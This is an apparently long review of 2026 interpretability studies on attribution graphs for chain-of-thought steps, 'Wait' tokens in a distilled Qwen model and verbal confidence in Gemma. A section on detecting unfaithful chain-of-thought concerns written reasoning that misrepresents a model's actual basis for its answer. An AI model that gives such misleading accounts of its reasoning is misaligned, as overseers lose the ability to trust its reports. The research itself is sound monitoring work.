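Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, built an attribution graph for each step of a model's written working. Instead of reading the graphs by hand, they reduced each one to a list of statistics and trained a classifier to predict from the list whether the step was correct. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an ordinary chat model, because they thought a reasoning model's backtracking and search would obscure the computation behind a single step.

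They replaced each MLP with a single-layer transcoder that has 131,072 features and keeps the 128 most active. They computed the graph at the last token of each step and pruned it. The statistics include the uncertainty of the model's next-token prediction, the number of active features, their average and maximum activation, their distribution over layers, the density of the graph, and the length of the shortest path from an input token to the output.

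Two of the datasets consist of generated expressions, one Boolean and one arithmetic. For these, the researchers kept a label only if a larger language model and a program that checked the values agreed on it. For the third dataset, a collection of school-level word problems called GSM8K, the larger model alone supplied the labels. The researchers discarded everything after the first wrong step in a solution, because it is unclear whether a valid calculation on a wrong number should count as correct.

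The main score is the AUROC, the chance that the classifier rates a random incorrect step as more likely to be wrong than a random correct one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50 percent.

| Dataset | Steps | Wrong steps | Best baseline | Graph classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 126,624 | 0.2% | 58.8% | 75.9% |
| Arithmetic | 155,434 | 1.2% | 76.5% | 92.5% |
| GSM8K | 8,737 | 6.6% | 62.6% | 70.2% |

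The best baselines use only the model's output probabilities or scores. Wrong steps are so rare that even the arithmetic result would be hard to use in practice. When set to catch 95 percent of the wrong steps, the classifier also flags 37 percent of the correct ones. In 10,000 steps, of which 120 are wrong, it would catch about 114 of the wrong ones and raise about 3,660 false alarms. Zhao and colleagues present the method as a research tool and consider it to need too much computation for routine checking.

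The result is harder to interpret as evidence about mechanisms than the scores suggest, because the baselines were weak. Most had no training on labelled steps, and the trained ones, which were probes on the average activation over a step, scored only between 53 and 56 percent. A more informative baseline would be a classifier trained on the transcoder activations without a graph. Zhao and colleagues came close to this when they removed one family of statistics at a time on the arithmetic data. Removing the measures of the graph's shape, such as density and path length, lowered the AUROC only from 92.5 to 90.9 percent, while removing the activation and influence statistics lowered it to 88.3 percent. The shape of the graph evidently adds little to the other statistics.

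A graph computed at the last token of a step traces the model's next prediction, after the model has already written any wrong number. When Zhao and colleagues instead computed the graph at the end of the previous step, the AUROC was 86.0 percent for arithmetic and 70.3 percent for GSM8K, and the GSM8K figure was no lower than before. Much of the signal is therefore present before the model makes the mistake, so the classifier may partly be detecting situations in which a mistake is likely rather than a fault in the computation itself. Difficulty does not fully explain the classifier's performance, because it kept its advantage among arithmetic expressions with the same number of operators.

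They also trained a classifier on each dataset and tested it on the others.

| Training data | AUROC on Boolean | AUROC on arithmetic | AUROC on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.9% | 69.6% | 44.4% |
| Arithmetic | 61.6% | 92.5% | 57.0% |
| GSM8K | 45.8% | 55.1% | 70.2% |
| All three | 65.2% | 90.5% | 70.6% |

When a classifier trained on one task was tested on another, it beat the best baseline in only one of six cases, from arithmetic to Boolean expressions, and did worse than guessing in two. These results show no sign of a general signature of faulty reasoning, although a single classifier can learn to detect errors in all three tasks.

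Zhao and colleagues corrected two mistakes by changing single features, to argue that the patterns are more than correlations. In the first, Llama was evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It added 5 and 9 correctly but then multiplied 7 by 14, and the classifier flagged that step. The researchers found a very active feature in the last layer that they associated with multiplication. When they set it to zero and generated the step again, the model added 7 to 14 and reached the correct answer, 147. In the second, the model evaluated −(5 + (4 × 9)) by subtracting 41 from −1. When the researchers amplified a multiplication feature, the model multiplied 41 by −1 instead, which gives −41.

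Both corrections worked, but they don't establish the paper's broader claim that the structural signatures are causally involved in the errors. The researchers changed one feature in each case, whereas the classifier uses statistics of the whole graph. Because the suppressed feature was in the last layer, removing it may simply have made the word "Multiply" less likely at the start of the step. To support the broader claim, the researchers could have suppressed the feature in many flagged steps and many correct ones, and counted how often each kind of answer changed. They describe the two examples as a proof of concept.

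### Detecting unfaithful explanations, and the limits of length

In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (May 2026), Shen, Tan and colleagues used the same Llama model and Zhao and colleagues' transcoders to detect written reasoning that misrepresents how the model reached its answer. They select a few tokens in each sentence, favouring those where the model was uncertain and where a different token would change what follows. They build a small attribution graph from these tokens and use a neural network to turn it into a vector. Then they compare the sequence of vectors with a second sequence, computed from the model's average activations on each sentence, and treat a large distance between the two as a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

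On four datasets, this detector agreed with human annotators in 69 to 78 percent of cases, compared with 53 to 74 percent for a language model that judged the text. The annotators had labelled each text by visible signs, such as reasoning that seems to justify an answer chosen in advance, and nobody had established what caused the answers. The researchers also trained the detector to produce large distances for the texts labelled unfaithful, so the distances do not independently confirm that the graphs capture the model's real reasons. A better test would use cases with known causes, such as answers given after a hint, where researchers have confirmed the hint's effect by changing it.

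All of these methods are very hard to use on reasoning models because the traces are so long. At Haiku's rate of 235 active features per token, a trace of 5,000 tokens has more than a million active features, and the computation needed for a complete graph grows in proportion to that number. Ameisen and colleagues reduce the computation by following only the most influential nodes backwards from the output. In Shen and colleagues' comparison, Zhao and colleagues' method ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte GPU for two of the four datasets. Selecting tokens cut the number to trace by 62 to 69 percent, but the texts were ordinary chains of thought rather than traces from reasoning models. Each graph also explains only one prediction, so a study of backtracking needs many graphs or a good reason for choosing a particular "Wait".

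*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) covers four reasoning models, but its graphs connect passages of text rather than internal features. A search of 2026 preprints found no graph of internal features for a commercial model with extended thinking, though companies may have made some without publishing them. The closest published case is a graph for the word "Wait" in a distilled Qwen model, built with transcoder adapters, a variant of the method.

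## An attribution graph for "Wait" in a distilled Qwen model

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, built attribution graphs for "Wait" that deliberately leave out most of the network. The graphs use adapter features, which represent only what reasoning training changed in the MLP layers, so few are active at once, and a graph can reach back over a thousand tokens of a trace. They worked mainly with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on traces from R1. In the graph they describe most fully, the model has just found the right answer to a competition problem. They found no adapter feature that checks the answer before the model writes "Wait".

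The distilled model probably learned to use "wait" by imitating R1's traces. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, counted fewer than 0.01 uses of "wait" per thousand tokens in the base model and between 3.4 and 6.0 in the distilled model, depending on the benchmark. When they trained the base model with reinforcement learning, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 16.9 to 76.0 percent, though the sampled answers contained no uses of "wait".

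### A transcoder for the difference

A transcoder adapter approximates only what training changed in an MLP layer, whereas an ordinary transcoder approximates the whole layer. The adapter is a sparse network that runs beside the base model's frozen MLP and adds its output to the MLP's. Suppose the base MLP outputs (2, 1, 0) for some token and the distilled model's MLP outputs (2, 1, 0.5). The adapter then only has to output (0, 0, 0.5), which a single feature can do.

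Layer ℓ of the resulting replacement model computes

$$\hat h'_\ell = \hat h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{\mathrm{distilled}}_\ell(\hat h_{\ell-1}), \qquad \hat h_\ell = \hat h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}^{\mathrm{base}}_\ell(\hat h'_\ell) + T_\ell(\hat h'_\ell),$$

where $T_\ell$ is the adapter. Attention layers and embeddings come from the distilled model, so each adapter feature stands for a change in an MLP. This avoids the misleading model-specific features that crosscoders can produce. But an adapter feature need not be a new concept. As Hu and colleagues point out, it may only rescale or slightly rotate something that the base MLP already wrote.

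Training adjusts only the adapters, and minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}(y,\hat y) + \sum_\ell \frac{\|\hat h_\ell-h_\ell\|_2^2}{\|h_\ell\|_2^2} + \mathcal L_{r\to t} + \mathcal L_{t\to r} + \lambda\sum_{\ell,i}\|d_{\ell,i}\|_2\,a_{\ell,i}.$$

The first term compares the next-token probabilities of the distilled model, $y$, with those of the replacement model, $\hat y$. The second compares their residual streams after every layer. The last is the usual sparsity penalty, where $a$ is a feature's activation and $d$ is the direction it writes.

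The two terms in the middle are the bridging loss. For $\mathcal L_{r\to t}$, the researchers run the replacement model up to some layer, pass its residual stream to the remaining layers of the distilled model, and penalise any departure from the distilled model's normal output. For $\mathcal L_{t\to r}$, they start in the distilled model and finish in the replacement. They switch at one randomly chosen layer per training step, because trying all 28 would take too much compute. The idea comes from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), which trained a transformer with mostly zero weights alongside an ordinary one and ran mixtures of the two so that the sparse model's layers could replace the ordinary model's.

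The bridging loss matters for attribution because without it, a later adapter could learn to correct an earlier one's mistakes, and the output would look right even though individual features matched nothing in the distilled model. When Hu and colleagues trained an adapter without this loss, its residual stream still matched closely, but the output diverged more when adapters replaced only some of the layers, especially the last ones. Evidently, a small squared error doesn't guarantee that later layers will process the copy as they would the original.

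### How close the copy is

The adapters have 8,192 features per layer, or about 229,000 in total. They were trained on 50,000 traces from another reasoning model, QwQ-32B. Hu and colleagues then compared predictions on 5 million tokens written by the distilled model. Top-1 error is the share of tokens for which two models disagree about the most likely next token.

| Model compared with the distilled model | Top-1 error |
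|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Hybrid: distilled model with the base model's MLPs | 28.5% |
| Sparsest adapter (0.1 active features per token) | 13.6% |
| Densest adapter (about 10 active features per token) | 9.2% |
| Hybrid with its MLPs fine-tuned to match the distilled model | 8.5% |

The hybrid is the replacement model without its adapters, so it shows the effect of every change outside the MLPs. The last row is a reference for how close any change to the MLPs could come with this kind of training. The densest adapter nearly reaches it, although ordinary transcoders typically need 20 to 200 active features per token. The researchers chose a version with 1.4 active features per token for the feature analysis and the graphs.

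The replacement model can also write whole traces, which is a harder test than predicting one token at a time. With the 1.4-feature adapter, it averaged 55.2 percent on four benchmarks and used about 7,200 tokens per response. The hybrid averaged 29.4 percent and used 1,200 tokens per response. Neither adding worked examples to the prompt nor refitting the rescaling parameters made the hybrid reason at length.

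Some of these traces fell into repetition, and the researchers cut them off where it began. They cut off 8.3 percent of the replacement model's responses (17.7 percent on AIME 2025) and 0.2 percent of the distilled model's. The hybrid's average was 31.6 percent, so its responses are short partly because many of them were cut off. A second set of adapters, for QwQ-32B and its base, almost matched the reasoning model's accuracy. For that pair the training traces came from the model itself, so a mismatch in training text probably explains much of the gap in the 7-billion-parameter pair.

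### Language, domain and reasoning features

Hu and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to classify each adapter feature based on the tokens it promoted and up to ten passages on which it was most active. They then removed each class of features from the adapter and generated new responses to the four benchmarks.

| Class | Share of features | Change in accuracy on removal | Change in length on removal |
|---|---|---|---|
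| General language, such as punctuation and common words | 48% | −2.7 points | −2,240 tokens |
| Mathematics, science and code | 37% | −1.7 points | −1,186 tokens |
| Reasoning-model behaviour | 9% | −2.9 points | −4,422 tokens |

Little of the difference between a base model and a reasoning model is classed as reasoning, but the classifier's instructions define that class narrowly. It covers hesitation, self-correction, verification and remarks about the model's own thinking. Words such as "therefore" count as language, and set-up phrases such as "let x be" count as mathematics. A feature that helps the model pick a good algebraic step would probably be classed as mathematics too. The 9 percent therefore measures how much of the change concerns the distinctive style of reasoning models, and is weak evidence of how much concerns reasoning in a broader sense.

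The researchers emphasise that the other two classes affect accuracy more relative to their effect on length. This is correct, but the reasoning features also had the largest absolute effect on accuracy, despite being the smallest class. The three accuracy changes are too similar to rank with confidence.

The labels also describe strong activations better than ordinary ones. When a language model used a feature's label to pick out passages that activate the feature, it was right 82 to 84 percent of the time for the strongest activations and 69 to 73 percent for activations sampled at random, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Labels based on strong activations have the same weakness as the SAE labels that Ma and colleagues criticised.

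Some of the reasoning features promote tokens such as "Wait", some are active on particular words, and others respond to a stage of the reasoning, such as revisiting an assumption. If hesitation depended on the model detecting a problem, the third kind would be natural candidates for the cause.

### "Wait" after a correct answer

The main graph uses a problem from AIME 2025 that asks for the sum of all bases $b > 9$ in which $17_b$ divides $97_b$. These numbers are $b+7$ and $9b+7$. Since $9b+7 = 9(b+7)-56$, the first divides the second only if $b+7$ divides 56, so $b$ must be 21 or 49. After about 1,100 tokens, the replacement model had correctly given the bases as 21 and 49 and their sum as 70, but the most likely next token was "Wait".

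The nodes of the graph are the input tokens, the adapter features and the scores of possible next tokens. Unlike the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, it has no nodes for what the base model's MLPs compute. Contributions pass through those MLPs, so an edge from one adapter feature to a later one includes whatever the base model did with the first feature's output in between. The graph also has no error nodes, because the replacement model wrote the trace. It therefore explains only why the replacement model wrote "Wait", and a separate test is needed to show that the explanation also holds for the distilled model.

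To compute the edges, the researchers used relevance propagation, which starts from the score of "Wait" and works backwards, dividing the score among each layer's inputs by fixed rules. Some of the rules keep the total constant from layer to layer. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, 2025) tested the method against activation patching on a task in which GPT-2 Large must choose the correct name from two. For the outputs of MLP layers, the method's estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with the effects measured by activation patching, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. This result is for whole MLP outputs in a smaller and older model, and edges between sparse features may be easier or harder to estimate.

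The largest contributors to "Wait" are what Hu and colleagues call hesitation output features, adapter features that directly promote hesitation tokens. Very few other adapter features feed into them. Those that do are mainly template features, which are active only on formatting in the prompt, such as the markers that open the user's and the assistant's turns. The rest of the input to the hesitation output features comes from the text through the base model's own computation. This fits Ward and colleagues' finding that the base Llama model already has a direction that can make its distilled version backtrack. Jake Ward worked on both studies, so the agreement is not entirely independent.

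Earlier hesitation words in the trace also directly raise the score of "Wait". The researchers attribute this to induction, a common mechanism by which language models continue patterns from earlier in the text. A model that has written "Wait" after several sentences is more likely to write it after the next one.

Neither the embedding of the proposed answer, 70, nor any adapter feature that verifies a result or expresses uncertainty contributed meaningfully. Graphs for other uses of "Wait" looked much the same, including one from the middle of a calculation and one where a typo in the prompt seemed to confuse the model.

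The template features can't determine when the model writes "Wait", because they are active before the model has written an answer to reconsider. They may work more like a switch that makes later layers produce text in the style of a reasoning model. In that case, the timing of "Wait" must depend on the input the hesitation output features get from the text.

### Removing the features and adding them back

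One graph can suggest an explanation for one token, so Hu and colleagues defined the two groups of features and searched the whole adapter for them. They counted a feature as a hesitation output feature if "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively" was among the ten tokens it promoted most, and found 4,812. They counted a feature as a template feature if at least 80 percent of its strongest activations fell at one fixed position in the chat format, which could be the opening of the trace, and found 811. Together, the two groups make up about 2.5 percent of the adapter's features.

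The researchers deleted these features from the full adapter and, in other runs, added them to the hybrid with no other adapter features present. They measured how often the model wrote "wait" in complete responses.

| Model | "Wait" per thousand tokens |
|---|---|
| Full adapter | 5.5 |
| Without hesitation output features | 1.5 |
| Without either group | 0.5 |
| Hybrid | near 0 |
| Hybrid with template features | 0.2 |
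| Hybrid with hesitation output features | 1.5 |
| Hybrid with both groups | 8.2 |

By the necessity formula given earlier, the two groups together score 1 − 0.5/5.5, or 0.91. Average response length fell from 7,800 to 3,500 tokens. The researchers acknowledge that the removal result is partly circular for "Wait" itself, because they had chosen most of these features for promoting hesitation words. The drop in length is better evidence, since a model that merely replaced "Wait" with another opening would have reasoned for just as long.

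The additions are more informative than the removals. If the groups worked separately, adding both should produce about 1.7 uses per thousand tokens, but it produced 8.2, which is more than the full adapter produces. The template features therefore make the hesitation output features much more effective, as the edges of the graph suggest. Adding 5,000 more features that are active just before hesitation tokens brought the rate back to normal without changing the length, perhaps because they let the model open its next sentence in more varied ways.

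As a control, the researchers removed or added random features. Even 50,000 of them had smaller effects than the 5,623 selected ones, which rules out that any large edit to the adapter would have the same effect. A closer control would select features by the same rule for four other common sentence openings, such as "so" and "then", and check whether removing them shortens responses as much. The selected features are "sufficient" only in combination with the distilled model's attention layers and embeddings, all of which the hybrid contains.

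The template features may do much more than prepare the model to hesitate. In the experiments on feature classes, the researchers added each class to a starting model that already averaged 46.5 percent on the benchmarks. This starting model appears to be the hybrid with only the template features. If so, those 811 features account for 17 points of the 26-point gap between the hybrid and the full adapter, while adding only about 270 tokens per response. Perhaps they mainly stop the hybrid from breaking down.

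### Shorter responses at little cost

With both groups removed, the replacement model was as accurate as before on MATH-500, AMC 2023 and GPQA Diamond, although its responses were less than half as long. On AIME 2025, the hardest mathematics set of the four, accuracy fell from 26 to 20 percent. The researchers' standard procedure gives 300 responses for this benchmark, ten for each of 30 problems. If the responses were independent, the standard error of the 6-point difference would be about 3.4 points, so the drop could be real or noise.

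*First Try Matters* (2025) makes the small drop in accuracy less surprising. It found that the text reasoning models write after their first candidate answer took up 17 to 48 percent of the tokens but improved accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. In most cases, fewer than 2 percent of the reflections changed a wrong answer to a right one. Removing the hesitation features saved a larger share of tokens than this later text used, so it probably also shortened the work before the first answer, where reconsidering might be more useful.

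Hu and colleagues also tested the features in the distilled model. This model has no adapter to delete features from, so the researchers instead subtracted what the selected features would have written to the residual stream. Subtracting at full strength made the output incoherent. At half strength, the responses became shorter, and accuracy fell slightly more than it had in the replacement model. The researchers suspect that the full subtraction changes the residual stream so much that later features receive unfamiliar inputs. The half-strength result supports the claim that the distilled model uses similar directions to prolong its reasoning. However, this test is cruder, and it does not show that the template and output features interact in the distilled model as they do in the replacement model.

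### Reflex or hidden check

One simple interpretation of the graph is that reasoning training taught the model to write "Wait" automatically whenever it finishes a step or states an answer. On this interpretation, the template features indicate that the text is a reasoning trace, the output features respond to familiar wording, and earlier hesitations make further ones more likely. *First Try Matters* gives this some support, since the models it covers reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

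But the base model's own computation could still check the answer. The graph contains nodes only for changes that training made, so a check that the base model could already perform would appear as a contribution from the text, and readers couldn't identify it as a check. The lack of a contribution from "70" is evidence against such a check, but it is not conclusive, because the graph misses any effect of the answer on attention if the propagation rules treat attention patterns as fixed, as is common.

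The answer in this example was correct, so a working check should have made "Wait" less likely, and the check should not be expected among the features that promote the word. Graphs for wrong answers would be a fairer test, especially if they were paired with graphs for correct answers in nearly identical wording.

Models of this kind contain information about whether their answers are correct. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes that predict from the hidden states whether an intermediate answer is right, with high accuracy and sometimes before the model has finished stating it. They conclude that the models fail to use this information. A probe alone can't establish that, but it fits a model that hesitates after right answers.

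Kou and colleagues designed a behavioural test that could help separate the two readings. They take a series of correct steps, make a copy with one arithmetic error, and record whether the model writes a hesitation marker within the next two sentences. The sensitivity of the marker is

$$d' = z(\text{rate after an error}) - z(\text{rate after correct steps}),$$

where $z$ converts a rate into standard deviations of a normal curve. If the rates are 60 and 40 percent, $d'$ is about 0.5. A pure reflex would give zero. In OLMo-3, a different family of models, reinforcement learning made hesitation markers more sensitive to errors and also more frequent in general, so hesitation in that family is at least partly a response to mistakes. Running the test on the distilled Qwen model, and comparing the activations of the hesitation output features on the two versions of each text, would show whether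 information about the error reaches them.

The other gap is attention, where the adapters don't break down what training changed. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) studied a small model trained only on a number game and identified 33 attention heads that attend back to the target number when the model reaches it. The paper found that disabling heads of this type can stop the model from verifying its answer. A check in the distilled Qwen model might also depend on attention.

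It is unclear how much the changes to attention contribute in this model. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, found attention heads that became active only after distillation. Disabling some of them lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model's scores on all four benchmarks, but in the 7-billion-parameter model three scores rose and one fell. Shao and Wu (2025), in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, found a similar difference between the two sizes when they copied only the output matrices of the attention layers from the distilled model into the base model. At 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 6.7 to 20 percent, close to the distilled model's 23.3. At 7 billion, accuracy hardly changed, although responses still became longer.

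The hybrid of Hu and colleagues seems to confirm that attention isn't enough at 7 billion parameters, but its frequent breakdowns suggest that it may have failed because the transplanted parts no longer fit together. Shao and Wu avoided that problem in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by training the attention output matrices in place, along with the rescaling parameters, embeddings and final output layer, while leaving the MLPs unchanged. This model scored 36.7 percent on AIME 2024, the same as one with every parameter trained. Their evaluation inserted "Wait" twice to prolong the reasoning, so it can't show whether changes to attention would make the model hesitate unprompted.

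## How stated confidence is computed

Hu and colleagues could not tell from their graphs whether the distilled Qwen model checks an answer internally before it writes "Wait". Such a check is easier to look for in verbalized confidence, because a researcher can ask the model for its confidence right after a short answer and read the reply from one forward pass. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, by Kumaran and colleagues, is the most extensive study of this behaviour using activation patching so far. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, a chat model with 62 layers, and had it rate its confidence in its own answers to trivia questions without writing any reasoning.

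### When the network computes a rating, and from what

In the main experiments, the prompt contains a question, the model's earlier answer, and a newline, followed by an instruction to rate how likely the answer is to be correct. The model chooses from ten classes, ranging from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and writes its choice after the colon that ends the prompt. Each class begins with a different token, so the next-token prediction at that colon gives the rating. The ratings carry some information about correctness, with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

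Under the just-in-time hypothesis, the network computes nothing about confidence until the final colon, where it uses the question and answer to produce a rating. Under the cached retrieval hypothesis, it assesses the answer as soon as the answer is complete, stores the result at a nearby position and retrieves it when it has to give a rating. The newline between the answer and the instruction to give a rating can help distinguish the two hypotheses, because attention reaches only earlier positions and the activations there cannot depend on the instruction. If those activations contain an assessment that controls the rating, the network made the assessment before it processed the instruction.

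The confidence rating could be based on the probabilities the model gave the answer's tokens as it wrote them, or on an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. If the model always picks the most probable token, no alternative had a higher probability at any step, so the model needs some other evaluation to conclude that its answer is wrong.

Strictly, the experiments concern an assessment that Gemma makes when it rereads its answer, before any request for a rating, which limits the claim that it makes the assessment while writing the answer. Kumaran and colleagues note that the newline's activation is the same whether the model generates the answer or reads it in the prompt, but this holds only if the preceding text is also the same. That text differed between the two prompts. When Gemma first wrote the answers, the confidence instruction came at the start of the prompt, whereas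 the later prompt introduces the answer as one the model gave before. The ratings from the two prompts correlated at 0.63.

### Steering, restoring and ablating single positions

To build a steering direction, Kumaran and colleagues took the average activation over 25 questions that Gemma rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average over 25 that it rated "No chance". Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the direction does not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. They scaled the direction to 3 percent of the residual stream's length, multiplied it by 2 or 5, and added it at one position and one layer.

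Steering at the newline moved the rating up and down, most strongly at layers 21 to 25, whereas the just-in-time hypothesis predicts no effect there. Steering at the final colon also moved the rating, but the effect peaked at layers 30 to 35, as expected if the information travels from the newline to the colon. Steering had no effect at the token after the newline, at an earlier colon in the instruction, or at the first token of the answer. These controls vary the position but not the direction. Steering with a vector fitted to shuffled ratings, like the one Eftekharizadeh fitted to scrambled cue labels, would have shown how much of the effect at the newline depends on confidence.

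Corrupt-and-restore patching tests whether the newline is sufficient. The researchers replaced the embeddings of all the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, which lowered Gemma's rating to the bottom class on questions it had rated highly. They then restored the normal activation at one position and one layer, leaving the damage everywhere else. For any measure $M$ of the output, the recovery is

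$$\text{recovery} = \frac{M_{\text{patched}}-M_{\text{corrupt}}}{M_{\text{clean}}-M_{\text{corrupt}}}.$$

If the normal rating is 0.85 and the corrupted one is 0.05, a rating of 0.25 after patching is a recovery of 25 percent. If the newline stored nothing that later layers use, its recovery would be near zero. At layer 25, its recovery was 24.3 percent, compared with −1.4 percent for the next token. Restoring the final colon after layer 30 recovered almost the whole rating, but this is nearly automatic because the model computes its output from that position.

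Mean ablation tests whether an otherwise unaltered run depends on the newline. The researchers replaced the newline's activation with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence questions. This disrupted some ratings, and the effect was again largest at layer 25. The same edit at the next token had no effect.

All these results are also consistent with the newline storing the answer itself and later layers computing the confidence from it.

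### Swapping activations between questions

The swaps mentioned earlier test this explanation. Kumaran and colleagues copied the newline's activation from one question (the donor) into the run on another (the recipient). They paired high- and low-confidence donors with high- and low-confidence recipients in every combination, used the same 400 recipients for both kinds of donor, and matched donors to recipients on question and answer length. If this explanation is right, the copied activation stores the answer to an unrelated question, and it should disrupt the recipient's rating to a similar degree whether the donor's rating was high or low.

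The ratings moved toward the donor's confidence in both directions, by more than swaps with donors of the same kind disrupted them. The effect peaked at layer 26 and was absent at the next token. This is the strongest of the single-position tests, but the swap transfers the entire vector, including anything else that differs between questions with high and low ratings, such as how obscure the question is. The experiment therefore does not isolate a variable that represents only confidence.

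### Blocking attention

The swaps show where the information is but not how it gets there, so the researchers also blocked attention between positions. They set chosen attention weights to zero, which stopped one position from taking information from another, and counted how often the rating's first token changed. They used the ten-class prompt and a much shorter one whose answer is a digit from 0 to 9. For the short prompt, they blocked attention across 12 layers at a time.

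| Prompt | Connection blocked | Ratings changed |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Final colon to newline | about 21% (peak at layers 30–36) |
| Short | Final colon to question and answer | about 10% |
| Short | Final colon to token after newline (control) | about 10% |
| Short | Newline to answer | about 20% (peak at layers 22–28) |
| Ten-class | Final colon to newline | no effect |
| Ten-class | All later tokens to newline | 20% |
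| Ten-class | All later tokens to answer | 70% |
| Ten-class | All later tokens except the newline to answer | 40% |

If the model computed confidence from scratch at the final colon, blocking attention from the colon to the question and answer should have changed many more ratings than the control did. The results for the short prompt instead suggest that information passes from the answer to the newline, then about eight layers later from the newline to the colon.

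The ten-class prompt complicates this account because it has more than a hundred tokens between the newline and the final colon. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that these tokens can pass along information about confidence, which would explain why blocking the direct connection had no effect. But the tokens can also attend to the answer themselves, and many of them come after the request for a rating. When only the newline could attend to the answer, 40 percent of ratings still changed, so the other tokens must get something from the answer that the newline does not supply. The experiments show that the computation does not happen only at the final colon, but some evaluation could still take place within the instruction. The paper describes cached retrieval as the dominant pathway, not the only one.

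It also leaves open which attention heads retrieve the stored confidence. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) searched two 3-billion-parameter models for the components that write the rating at the end of the prompt. They selected cases where the model was confidently wrong and became less confident when they replaced its answer with the correct one. They then scored components with a form of attribution patching that averages the gradient over five points between the two runs, which reduces errors from curvature. The important components were mostly MLP layers in the middle and later parts of the network, along with a few attention heads. Several early MLP layers in the Llama model scored highly but had no effect when the researchers replaced their activations one at a time. The researchers interpret these layers as relays, but errors in the gradient estimates could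 produce the same result.

Replacing the ten highest-scoring components' activations with averages cut the Llama model's calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, from 0.57 to 0.02 on one dataset. This shows that the components affect the level of stated confidence, but the ratings may not have become more informative. A model that gave every answer the same rating, equal to its overall accuracy, would have no calibration error.

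### How far the edits went beyond natural variation

To check whether their edits pushed the network into unusual states, Kumaran and colleagues compared how much the edits changed the activations at layer 25 with how much the activations differed across 3,000 ordinary questions. At the newline, 90 percent of pairs of unedited activations from different questions had a cosine similarity between 0.998 and 1.000 and a ratio of lengths between 0.90 and 1.10. The ablated and corrupted activations, and those steered at strength 2, were within these ranges when compared with the originals.

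At strength 5, steering gave similarities of 0.992 to 0.994, which are outside the natural range, although the paper describes all the edits as within it. A similarity of 0.998 corresponds to an angle of about 3.6 degrees, and 0.992 to about 7.3 degrees, so the stronger edit turned the vector about twice as far as nearly all natural differences do. The same edit moved activations about as far at the next token without affecting the rating, so disturbance alone is unlikely to explain the effect at the newline.

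The check is also fairly coarse. Natural activations at the newline are almost parallel, presumably because much of the vector is the same for every question. Similarity and length measure how far an edit moves the vector, but an edit of ordinary size can still move it in a direction that ordinary questions never produce.

### Token probabilities or a separate evaluation

To find out what the rating is based on, the researchers trained linear probes to predict it from the activations, and compared them with six summaries of the answer's token log-probabilities. These were the mean, minimum, maximum and variance, and the values for the first and last tokens. Together the six explained 10 percent of the variance in stated confidence. The share that only the activations explain is

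$$R^2_{\text{unique}} = R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{probabilities}},$$

and at the newline it reached 38 percent, at layer 40. The activations and the summaries together therefore explained about 48 percent.

Interventions also support the conclusion that the confidence rating is not a readout of the signals that produced the answer. The network computes the probabilities for the answer's first token at the colon just before the answer, so if the rating were such a readout, editing activations there should change it. Steering, patching and ablating at the colon affected the rating no more than they did at the control position.

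This is good evidence that stated confidence is not a simple readout of the chosen tokens' probabilities. But six numbers are a rather poor summary of the model's output distribution, because they omit the probabilities of rival answers and how often the model would give the same answer if sampled again. A better summary might account for some of the 38 percent.

### Decodable and causal information

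Besides the token after the newline, probes could also read confidence at the earlier colon in the instruction, where steering had no effect either. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that the newline stores a confidence $c$ as the number $a$, that attention copies it to the next token as $b$, and that the final colon uses only the newline:

$$a = c, \qquad b = c, \qquad \text{rating} = 1\cdot a + 0\cdot b.$$

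If $c$ is 0.8, a probe can read 0.8 from either position. Changing $a$ to 0.2 lowers the rating to 0.2, but changing $b$ to 0.2 leaves it at 0.8. A probe's accuracy at $b$ depends on whether $c$ can be recovered from $b$, not on how much the rest of the network uses $b$. Attention copies information to many later positions, so unused copies are probably common.

If the rating can draw on either copy, ablating one may have no effect even when the rating normally uses it. Corrupt-and-restore patching is less prone to this error because it corrupts all the copies and then restores only one. The token after the newline also showed no effect in this test, which is stronger evidence that the rating doesn't use it than a failed ablation would be.

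### A reasoning model with confidence spread over its trace

A backup of this kind probably explains why ablating the newline after a response had no more effect than ablating the next token in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model from Mistral AI. Kumaran and colleagues had the model reason about TriviaQA questions in up to 1,024 tokens, then gave it back the whole response and asked it to rate its confidence. Patching activations at the newline restored a substantial part of the rating, and swapping them shifted the rating in the expected directions.

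The amount of information about confidence, measured with probes, increased along the reasoning trace and was about as high at the trace's last token as at the newline. This may explain why removing the newline's copy makes little difference, if the final colon can also take the information from the trace. The paper proposes this explanation but doesn't test it, which could be done by ablating the newline and the end of the trace together.

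Magistral was also a difficult model for this experiment because it gave about 92 percent of its answers the highest rating. The swaps worked mainly when the donor was high-confidence and the recipient was low-confidence. All the ratings were of finished responses, so they do not show whether a similar assessment follows each answer proposed inside a trace.

### Detecting errors

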